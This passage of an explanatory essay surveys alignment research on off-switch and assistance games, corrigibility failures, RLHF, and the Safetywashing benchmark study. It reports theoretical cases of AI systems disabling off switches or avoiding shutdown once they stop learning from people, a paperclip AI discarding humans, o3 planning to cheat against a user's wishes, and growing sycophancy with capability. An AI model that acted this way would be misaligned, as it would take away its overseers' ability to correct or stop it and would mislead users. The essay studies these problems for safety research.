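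Suppose that she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not the ticket suits her. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 20 × ε = 8 − 12ε, which is more than 4 as long as ε is below one third. A better preference model that makes the assistant more confident about the ticket changes the comparison.

| Confidence that the ticket suits her | Value of buying at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if she errs less often than |
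|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12ε | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11ε | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1ε | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10ε | Never |

At 99 per cent, the assistant should overrule anyone who misjudges more than about one ticket in fifty, which probably includes most people. The better preference model has therefore weakened the assistant's reason to defer.

The paper itself uses a Boltzmann model of human error, which makes costly mistakes rarer, and finds the same trade-off. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

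Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here E[π′] is the average rate at which the human's probability of approving the action rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's incentive to defer rises with its uncertainty about the action's value and with the quality of the human's judgement, and falls when the robot strongly expects the action to be good or bad.

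A well-designed robot may sometimes refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In their calculations, a robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one gets little done. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot facing a person who reasons imperfectly leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain, and warns against building AI systems on preference models that ignore uncertainty.

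The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. Only the assistant knows whether its deletion program was written for the old version or the new one. Running the old program is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while running the new program is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

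If the assistant always waits for permission, her best policy is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0, for an average of 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs the old program without asking and waits only with the new one. So even when the human is perfectly rational, an assistant that serves her well will sometimes act without her permission. Garber and colleagues, including Russell, also found cases in which giving the human more information made the assistant defer less. The two could solve the problem with the files by exchanging ordinary messages, but an AI may know far more than it can explain to anyone.

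### Fully updated deference

Waiting for the human's decision is the robot's only way to learn in the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky and MIRI made this the centre of their case against Russell's approach, under the name of the problem of fully updated deference. The argument runs as follows:

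1. An uncertain machine defers because a person's decision tells it something about its objective.
2. A capable machine can learn the same things in other ways, by watching people, reading what they write and questioning them.
3. Once it has learned everything worth learning, an order to stop tells it nothing new, so it has no reason to obey.
4. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down even while it is still uncertain.

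The ticket example shows the second step. If the traveller is wrong 10 per cent of the time, waiting for her is worth 6.8. Suppose the assistant could instead disable its switch and search her messages, which reduces the value by 0.5 but lets it judge the ticket with an error rate of 1 per cent. This is worth 8 − 0.12 − 0.5, or 7.38, which is more than 6.8, so the assistant stops waiting for her.

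A machine that is uncertain about people's preferences can still be dangerous if it has learned the wrong goal, because its uncertainty may not be about the preferences that matter. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to keep people around until it can ask them. Once it learns that the answer is red, it has no further use for them. Both Russell and Yudkowsky replied to the post.

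Uncertainty makes a machine defer only while it expects to learn something from the person, so it can stop deferring before it becomes certain. Yudkowsky argues that the machine will stop investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and will then act on the average of the remaining possibilities. This agrees with a standard result, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite, that an agent that can't learn any more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average were its known reward.

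### A plus sign in place of a minus

Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a much simpler fault can remove the incentive to defer. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Because θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows θ and advises the robot.

In one case in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign in place of the minus, and the robot calculates the risky action as worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ. In 5 per cent of games, the robot is faulty and θ = 1. Each of these games loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 across all games. The most anyone can win is 2, so the game isn't worth playing.

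Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot can interpret an order to stop perfectly well as evidence about θ, but by its own formula it should continue in either case. Carey then tries several repairs:

- The programmers can hard-code the robot to obey the switch. This works, and the game becomes worth 0.9 on average, unless the robot can find a route on which nobody can press the switch.
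- They can reward the robot heavily for shutting down. The faulty robots then shut down, but so do the working ones, and nobody gains anything.
- They can compensate the robot for whatever it would lose by shutting down. It then leaves the switch alone if avoiding it costs a little, but avoids it if there is a little to gain, for example by using the switch's parts for something else.

Another of Carey's cases shows how a safeguard that other researchers had proposed can fail. Under this safeguard, a robot obeys orders for a trial period and then acts on its own judgement only if its model predicted those orders accurately. Suppose the robot's software mistakenly gives a good action and a bad one the same label. The human keeps choosing the good action, so the robot's predictions appear perfect. After the trial, the robot performs the bad action every time, which means it will never shut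 down if shutting down was the good action.

The theorems about deference assume that the robot updates its beliefs correctly from a correct model, so they don't cover these robots. Carey's 10 per cent is only an illustration, but Skalse and Abate expect every model of human behaviour to contain some error. Carey concludes that engineers should build a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify rigorously and works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system would also need a slight incentive to keep the module.

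### Keeping the truth among the possibilities

Russell's main reply is that the paperclip AI breaks his second principle. It gives zero probability to every human preference that doesn't involve coloured paperclips, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero. Designers should begin with a weak prior that rules nothing out. A machine with such a prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing people.

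He also denies that the machine could safely ignore people while it studied them. In the off-switch game, "keep observing" is an action like any other, so the machine should announce it and wait for the human's decision, unless it already knows what that will be. And if the machine's objective were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9 per cent of what the right one would, they would probably be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

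The first reply works for Carey's sign error. Suppose the robot assigns a 10 per cent probability to its formula having the wrong sign, and expects people to order a stop by mistake only 1 per cent of the time. When people order it to stop, the probability that the sign is wrong and θ is 1 rises from 5 per cent to about 84 per cent. The robot now calculates that continuing is worth about −38, so it stops.

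But someone had to think of the sign error in advance. Uncertainty about θ would not help the robot that confuses two actions, because its mistake is not about θ. To be safe in this way, a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Carey points out that such reasoning is far beyond any computer, so engineers would need shortcuts, which can also contain errors.

Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than a list of them, but he doubts that anyone knows how to state one. He says such a rule would produce a machine that never needed to be stopped, which is different from one that people can stop. Astral Codex Ten says the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. If this is possible, Yudkowsky's argument succeeds; otherwise, Russell's does.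 Carey's cases support Yudkowsky, since they show that ordinary software faults are enough to cause this.

Even a machine that gives the truth a fair probability may learn it too slowly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more to make one of two shapes. For the first shape, the next block has to go at the side, and for the second it can go at the side or on top. The person wants the first shape and puts her block at the side. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have done the same half the time, so its belief in the first shape rises only from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). A belief of 0.2 rises to 0.33, and the robot completes the wrong shape. The person can't prevent this mistake whenever the robot starts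 with more than two-thirds confidence in the wrong shape.

A robot does better if it treats her move as a deliberate signal. It reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean she wants the first. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in games like this one, a single move is enough to correct the robot, whatever it believed before. The method assumes that people choose their moves partly to communicate, which they may not. The robot's initial list of possible shapes must also include the right one, so the method addresses the worry about slow learning but not Carey's.

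### From Minecraft to language models

Assistance games remained tiny for years because the computation needed to solve them grows so fast with their size. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found an exponentially faster way to solve them in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but most researchers still worked with about ten possible goals or fewer.

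*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a version of Minecraft, a game of building with blocks, a person has the plan of a house, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help build it. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

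PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, failed almost completely. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Even with extra help, it built only 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block the person wants in each position and what they will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to test sequences of actions before choosing one, much as chess programs do. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's own building actions from 200 to 158.

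Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models of how people build. The models that assumed nearly perfect choices, including one close to the Boltzmann model, predicted real people badly and built much too fast. Those that only copied the recordings built too slowly. A model that combined copying and planning came closest to how people built, and the researchers used it as the simulated person when training their final assistant.

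Human participants then rated that assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. When it had built a wall too high and a participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

This is real deference, learned without any instruction to defer, but the conditions were favourable. The assistant's predictions could represent any arrangement of blocks, so the true goal was always among the possibilities, as Russell requires. The researchers also had the plans and could score every block correctly during training, and there was no off switch. In one of the failed PPO experiments, they rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building. The same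 ability to predict the plan could therefore lead an assistant to help or obstruct the person, depending on the reward.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models. It describes REVOIR, an agent that handles ambiguous requests by listing possible meanings, weighing them and predicting how the user would answer a question under each. REVOIR asks only if the expected improvement is worth bothering the user. On a household planning task it reached preference satisfaction rates of 56 to 59 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask good questions, and did so with roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it often acted rather than asking first.

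Ordinary reasoning models did not learn to ask for clarification on their own. They asked less often as the researchers increased the amount of reasoning, so greater capability may not make models more likely to ask. A language model played the user in all these tests, and real people may be harder to predict. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) finds that the choice of simulated user also affects training. Larger simulators produced better assistants if they had learned from real people's messages, but not if they were only playing a role.

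*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods that provably learn to play these games well over many rounds. They guarantee about 63 per cent (1 − 1/*e*) of the reward that the best pair of strategies would earn, and no efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The guarantee assumes that the person also follows a prescribed method and that their preferences don't change in response to the assistant, though real preferences might.

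### The same preference model in different machines

Two travel assistants can both correctly estimate an 80 per cent chance that a ticket suits a traveller and still behave differently. One treats its best estimate as a settled objective and buys the ticket at once. The other aims to serve the traveller and treats her answer as evidence of what she wants, so it waits for that answer before buying. The difference comes entirely from their objectives and how they treat uncertainty.

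Other work obtains deference without uncertainty about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert a goal so that a system pursuing it accepts shutdown and has no reason to press or protect the shutdown button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that adding a small set of objectives is enough to produce deference in a version of the off-switch game. If these designs work in practice, people could correct a machine even if it modelled their preferences poorly.

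Preference models still contribute to safety in Russell's design. An assistant can't learn from a refusal without some model of how people's wishes lead to their decisions, and a more accurate model can prevent harm directly. The table shows how often the traveller ends up with an unsuitable ticket if she makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time.

| The assistant's confidence | How often the ticket really suits her | What it does | Unsuitable tickets bought |
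|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Waits | 2% |
| 99% | 99% | Buys at once | 1% |
| 99% | 80% | Buys at once | 20% |

The confident assistant in the second row is slightly safer than the one that waits, because its confidence is justified. The one in the third row is ten times as harmful as the one that waits, and the user has no chance to stop it. Both have the same confidence, so confidence alone doesn't show which is safer. The safety in Russell's proposal therefore comes from the objective and from uncertainty that matches the evidence. Improving a preference model adds to that safety only if the model's confidence remains justified. A developer who reports that an assistant now predicts users' wishes correctly nine times in ten should also report how often it is wrong when it is 99 per cent sure.

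## Whether training on human preferences mainly makes models more capable

The assistants in Russell's design learn about one person and stay uncertain about what they have learned. Chatbots learn about human preferences more crudely, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains them to score well on a reward model. Christiano and other safety researchers developed RLHF to get AI systems to do what people want. Other safety researchers argue that it mostly makes models more capable, because people prefer clever answers to stupid ones.

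### From comparisons to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text from the internet, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in four steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
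2. **Comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.
3. **Reward model.** The researchers trained a second network to read a prompt and an answer and give the answer a number, its reward. Answers that contractors ranked higher were supposed to get higher numbers.
4. **Optimisation.** The model from the first step answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the model to raise its scores. A penalty discouraged it from drifting far from where it had started.

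The third step relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that connects rewards with choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two answers have the same reward, the formula predicts that half the raters will prefer each. As the gap in reward grows, the predicted share who prefer the higher-reward answer approaches 100 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. If a share *p* of raters prefer one answer, the formula implies that its reward exceeds the other's by ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

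Suppose that raters compare short programs that differ in one respect at a time.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code or wrong code | 90% | 2.20 |
| A warm tone or a neutral one | 60% | 0.41 |
| Correct code or code with a well-hidden bug | 55% | 0.20 |

Training rewards correct code over five times as much as a warm tone, so a model that learns from these raters has a strong incentive to program well. This incentive fails in the last row, where raters can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones and training rewards warmth twice as much as correctness.

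The gaps measure how often raters agree, not how much they care. The formula is the Boltzmann model with β set to 1, so it can't be used to distinguish strong preferences from reliable choices. The gap is 0.41 if 60 per cent of raters mildly like a warm tone, and it is still 0.41 if 60 per cent love it and the other 40 per cent can't stand it.

In the fourth step, the model maximises the reward minus a penalty:

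*r* − λ ln(new probability of the answer / original probability of the answer).

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes drifting. If training finds the best balance between reward and drift, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap / λ). With λ at 1, the odds of correct code over wrong code go up ninefold. A model that used to solve a problem one time in ten would then solve it half the time, but one that solved it one time in a million would still nearly always fail. A smaller λ lets training change the odds more, but also gives the model more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Whatever λ is, an answer that the model never produces during training can't earn a reward. One round of RLHF therefore mostly makes a model do more often what it could already do sometimes, though developers can collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process.

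### The argument against learning task preferences

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give the standard argument that this kind of work is a poor choice for safety researchers. Its premises and conclusions are:

1. Greater general capability makes AI systems safer in some ways and more dangerous in others, so its overall effect on safety is unclear.
2. Safety research should therefore improve safety by more than ordinary progress would have done anyway, and should ideally leave general capability alone.
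3. Users prefer smarter models.
4. So training a model on task preferences, such as which summary or program people like better, can amount to making it smarter in general.
5. Safety researchers should model enduring human values instead, including goods such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship.

They call the unwanted gain in the fourth step a capability externality. They say it depends on which preferences researchers model, so their criticism applies only to some preference modelling.

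The second premise requires comparing a method's effects on safety and capability. If two methods raise a safety score by the same amount but only one also makes the model better at everything else, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the one that doesn't, because nobody can say whether the more capable model is less risky overall. They ask researchers to measure both effects and report the balance. *What just happened?*, an essay looking back on the field, describes the alignment community's plan in similar terms, though its author doubts that MIRI was actually following it. *A note about differential technological development* goes further. It treats the time left before AGI as the scarce resource, and argues that a project that shortens that time can do net harm even if it advances alignment more than capability.

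In a post about research priorities, Hendrycks and a co-author give a second reason for the fifth step, which is that they expect task preferences to be a poor guide when the world changes drastically. Knowing which of two film recommendations somebody liked won't help a machine much in an unprecedented emergency, but knowing that well-being and impartiality matter might. They also list objections to their proposal, including that ethics is too unsettled to leave to a machine and that modelling people's preferences would be more modest.

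Few people in this debate dispute the first premise. The third and fourth concern what raters reward and what training then does, and InstructGPT provides evidence on both.

### A small model that people preferred to a large one

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in several sizes. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model can't have contained nearly as much knowledge, but it was better at following instructions. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of more story ideas, while the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT wrote about the frog.

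So users want a model that applies its skill to their request, not just one with more knowledge or skill. GPT-3 often failed to apply its skill in this way. Whether fixing this counts as a gain in capability depends on what GPT-3 could already do when prompted well. Adding worked examples to its prompt helped a good deal. Contractors preferred the large InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, but to GPT-3 with examples only 71 per cent. The training also seems to have drawn on abilities GPT-3 already had, because the reinforcement learning used less than 2 per cent as much computation as GPT-3's original training.

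The other measurements give a fuller idea of what the training changed.

| What Ouyang and colleagues measured | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Made-up facts in tasks such as summarising a given text | 21% against 41% |
| Toxic answers when the prompt asked for respect | About a quarter fewer |
| Toxic answers when the prompt asked for toxicity | Many more |
| Social bias | No clear improvement |
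| Tests of reading comprehension and translation | Worse at first, then mostly recovered |

Much of this pattern is greater obedience. InstructGPT was more polite when people asked it to be, but also nastier when they asked for that. This is progress in intent alignment by Christiano's definition, because the model did more of what its operator wanted. It is much less clearly progress in safety, and Ouyang and colleagues call the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation.

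The last row is awkward for Hendrycks and Mazeika, who advise researchers to look for capability externalities by checking accuracy on standard tests. Preference training made GPT-3 worse on several of those tests, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI removed most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the process, after which InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on one test, HellaSwag. Measured this way, the externality was small or negative. But RLHF improved the model more than making it a hundred times larger did, judged by what OpenAI's customers cared about.

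Hendrycks and Mazeika could answer that the customers' measure is the one that matters, because a model that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to criminals. This worry is reasonable, but their argument was about intelligence, not usefulness.

Raters' approval also did not match truthfulness in one case. Most sizes of InstructGPT were more truthful than the GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which people preferred to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of its own size.

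### The Safetywashing study

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika joined a larger group that tried to settle such questions by measurement. Their paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), is named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. The group wanted to know which safety benchmarks a company could improve just by building a bigger model.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71 per cent of the variation across the 12 benchmarks, and each model's value on it became its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely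 the two rankings matched. A rank correlation of 100 per cent means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −100 per cent that one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers that a language model, standing in for human raters, judges to be good | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning votes from members of the public, who compare two anonymous models | 62.1% |
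| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer back to them | −66.8% |

The average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 67.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues concluded that MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the usual measures of alignment with human preferences, were very similar to capability benchmarks. They based their case on the measurements, not on the intuitive arguments for and against alignment research that they called dubious. Those arguments include the complaint that "alignment" has in practice narrowed to business alignment, meaning good performance at jobs like summarising, copy-editing and completing code.

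That comparison makes their conclusion look a little stronger than it is. The 67.5 per cent is a correlation between single benchmarks, but they compared MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena with a score built from 12. A combined score contains less noise, so a benchmark of the same kind should correlate more closely with it than with any one of its parts. If 12 benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5 per cent, a thirteenth of the same kind should correlate with their average at about 81 per cent. Two hard question-answering tests outside the 12, GPQA and QuALITY, correlated with the combined score at 77.7 and 88.8 per cent, about as expected. MT-Bench fits this pattern. Chatbot Arena overlaps with capability but seems to measure something else as well, although with only 26 models its true correlation could plausibly be between about 30 and 80 per cent.

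The ETHICS result counts against Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposed alternative. Knowledge of moral norms correlated with capability even more strongly than the preference benchmarks did, so researchers can't avoid capability externalities just by switching from preferences to values. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model's knowledge of ethics improves with capability, while its tendency to act on that knowledge may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring it.

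Their sycophancy result fits that suggestion, since more capable models were more likely to give users the answer they wanted to hear. Models without any chat training showed nearly the same trend, at −65.6 per cent, so RLHF can't be the whole explanation. A larger model may be better at working out what a user believes and continuing the conversation to match, much as Codex seems to have matched the carelessness of the programmer whose code it was continuing. If so, better preference modelling made these models less honest.

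### What a correlation between models can show

A high correlation between capability and preference scores doesn't show that they measure the same thing, or that training on preferences raises capability. Two things can be correlated because both depend on a third. In a primary school, for example, children with bigger feet read better because they are older, and reading lessons don't make their feet grow.

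The choice of models makes this problem worse. All 26 were chat models, already tuned by their developers to follow instructions, so differences in their scores will mostly reflect capability and show very little about what the tuning achieved. Measuring that effect requires comparing models with and without tuning, which is roughly what Ouyang and colleagues did with GPT-3. Ren and colleagues did analyse untuned models separately, and some of the best of them beat many chat models on MT-Bench. So a large enough advantage in capability can outweigh the tuning, just as the tuning outweighed a large advantage in size in the InstructGPT study.

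A reader raised a related objection in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work done on them, so capability and safety could rise together without either causing the other. A company could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. adamk agreed that the correlations don't show causation and may not last as training methods change, but defended them as a first guess at which safety problems will persist as models grow.

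The summary also says that the ideal is to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. People don't have to worry much about a property that improves automatically with every new model. A high correlation with capability is therefore a reason for safety researchers to work on other properties, but it isn't evidence that the property is unimportant. The correlation may even be the result of earlier successful safety research.

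### Later measurements

The models in the Safetywashing study, such as Llama-2 and Mixtral, are now far behind the best models, but newer studies support parts of its findings.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) comes closest to repeating the result for Chatbot Arena. Among 23 models, those that ranked high in the Arena generally did well on other benchmarks too, and the top model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was among the best three on eight out of ten. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) looked at which skills Arena voters reward. General comprehension and confident recall consistently helped a model, whereas following instructions and making social or ethical judgements helped only when voters' questions called for them. The paper attributes this to the questions, not to indifference among voters. People who mostly ask for facts will mostly reward factual knowledge,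 so whether users prefer smarter models depends partly on what they ask.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were closer to rankings on capability benchmarks than to one another. One item from BBQ, a popular test of bias, shows how this can happen. The model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly, so a model that reasons better will score higher even if it is no less biased. The study had no category for human preferences or sycophancy, so it supports the general suspicion about safety benchmarks but doesn't test whether that suspicion holds for preference training.

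In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents. Models with more academic knowledge tended to be better at completing retail customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at refraining from blackmail and from leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Like the sycophancy result, this suggests that models don't automatically behave more safely as they gain knowledge.

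Wang and colleagues also give a good reason to distrust small samples. In their first nine models, academic knowledge had a correlation of 0.85 with the ability to recognise harmless behaviour as harmless. After they had tested 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. The Safetywashing study used 26 models, only six more.

It may be a mistake to treat safety as one quantity. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the Safetywashing data for nine benchmarks and found that, apart from three tests of jailbreak resistance, many of them barely correlated with each other. A developer who improves "the balance between safety and capability" therefore has to specify which kind of safety they mean.

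### Whether raters report preferences at all

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes the assumption, shared by everyone cited so far, that RLHF learns what raters prefer. In its account, a rater who compares two answers about tax law judges which is better by the standards the company gave her, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and not which would improve her own life. The paper calls this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement.

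To train InstructGPT, OpenAI chose contractors with a screening test, gave them detailed instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It asked them to work out what each prompt's author intended. Even so, two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73 per cent of the time.

The standards given to contractors can visibly affect a model's answers. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Few users can have wanted that answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. The contractors were applying a norm, and the reward model learned to apply it even where it made no sense.

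This weakens the argument against task preferences, because it makes those preferences harder to distinguish from values. A single comparison of two summaries can reward fluent writing, honesty about what the source says, and refusal to insult anybody. How much of the training goes towards capability then depends heavily on the instructions to raters, which developers can change. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

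But correct code is better than wrong code by almost any standard of good assistance. Raters who carefully apply a norm of helpfulness will still prefer the more capable model, so Tan and colleagues' point implies that the capability externality is smaller but still exists.

Tan and colleagues separate learning how to assist people from learning what a particular person wants. RLHF as OpenAI practised it does the first. Its reward model represented the combined judgement of 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, about what a good answer looks like. It had no information about an individual user, such as a traveller who has a meeting at two and hates changing planes. An assistant needs both kinds of knowledge, and an experiment that improves one may not improve the other.

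Treating raters' judgements as preferences can also produce the wrong rule. Tan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that could write them copyrighted stories, and most say yes. This shows what people would enjoy, but a developer who wanted to know what the model ought to do should probably have asked the copyright holders, and perhaps given them a veto.

Tan and colleagues accept that a single reward can work well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people can usually say how much comfort they would give up to save an hour. They object to using a single reward to model everything a person values.

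### Understanding intent as part of both

Hendrycks and Mazeika worry about the overlap between alignment and capability. The 2025 essay *Alignment is capability* draws the opposite conclusion from it, arguing that understanding what people intend is part of both, so it makes no sense to treat either as a side effect of the other.

There is considerable support for the view that training on human preferences mainly makes models more capable. Most requests leave out nearly everything that matters, and an assistant that can't fill the gaps isn't much use, however well it does in exams. GPT-3's reply to the request for a frog story failed by either standard. *Alignment and capabilities*, an earlier essay, argues that because programmers intend a chess program to win, a version that wins more often is both more capable and closer to what they intended. It adds that debate, which OpenAI researchers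 had proposed as an alignment technique, also made image classification more accurate. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* goes further and encourages researchers to look for projects that advance both capabilities and alignment.

If this is right, the second premise of the argument against task preferences sets a requirement that safety researchers often can't meet. Nobody can teach an assistant to understand what people mean without making it more useful. A rule against capability externalities would then exclude some work that prevents misunderstandings, along with work that only makes models more capable.

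However, the essay's conclusion covers only understanding, and alignment also requires a system to act on what it understands. OpenAI's o3 could correctly state that its plan to cheat was against the user's wishes. It is more informative to say that o3 had the capability and used it for something else. Calling a model less capable because it ignores a request it understands would make "capable" mean "useful to this user", and the word would no longer cover the skills that would make a disobedient model dangerous.

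The chess example works only because the programmers want nothing except victory. Suppose a father sets up the program to play against his seven-year-old daughter. He wants her to enjoy herself and gradually improve, and a stronger program that just beats her sooner would not help with either. To give her a good game, the program has to estimate how well she plays and which mistakes she is ready to notice. This is a skill, and a better model of the girl would improve it. But the program also has to use that skill to teach her rather than to win faster. If its makers train it on the stars she awards after each game, and she gives five stars whenever she wins, it may learn to lose every time.

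## Whether companies would do this research anyway

The father in the chess example would probably pay for a program that could judge how well his daughter plays. If enough parents would pay for one, some company will build it, and a safety foundation that funded the same research would only get it built sooner. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, thought this was true of preference learning in general.

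### Critch's argument

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, rated ten areas of AI research by how much they would help to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. Preference learning tied for last place, for these reasons:

1. Preference learning has always been crucial to advertising, so companies already pay for it and will continue to.
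2. The likeliest use of a new result is to model consumers just well enough to make products they want to use or advertisements they want to click on.
3. Progress therefore mainly brings products to market sooner.
4. When those products are powerful AI systems, earlier release leaves less time to agree on treaties and other rules for them.
5. So a contribution to preference learning does little for humanity's survival.

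Critch makes the fourth point about alignment research as a whole, which includes preference learning. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), he called the Netflix Prize an alignment problem because Netflix was paying people to work out what its customers wanted. He said researchers had described alignment between a system and its user as early as 2002, but academics neglected it until AI became profitable.

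His scores for some of the ten areas, out of 10, were as follows.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Predicted neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

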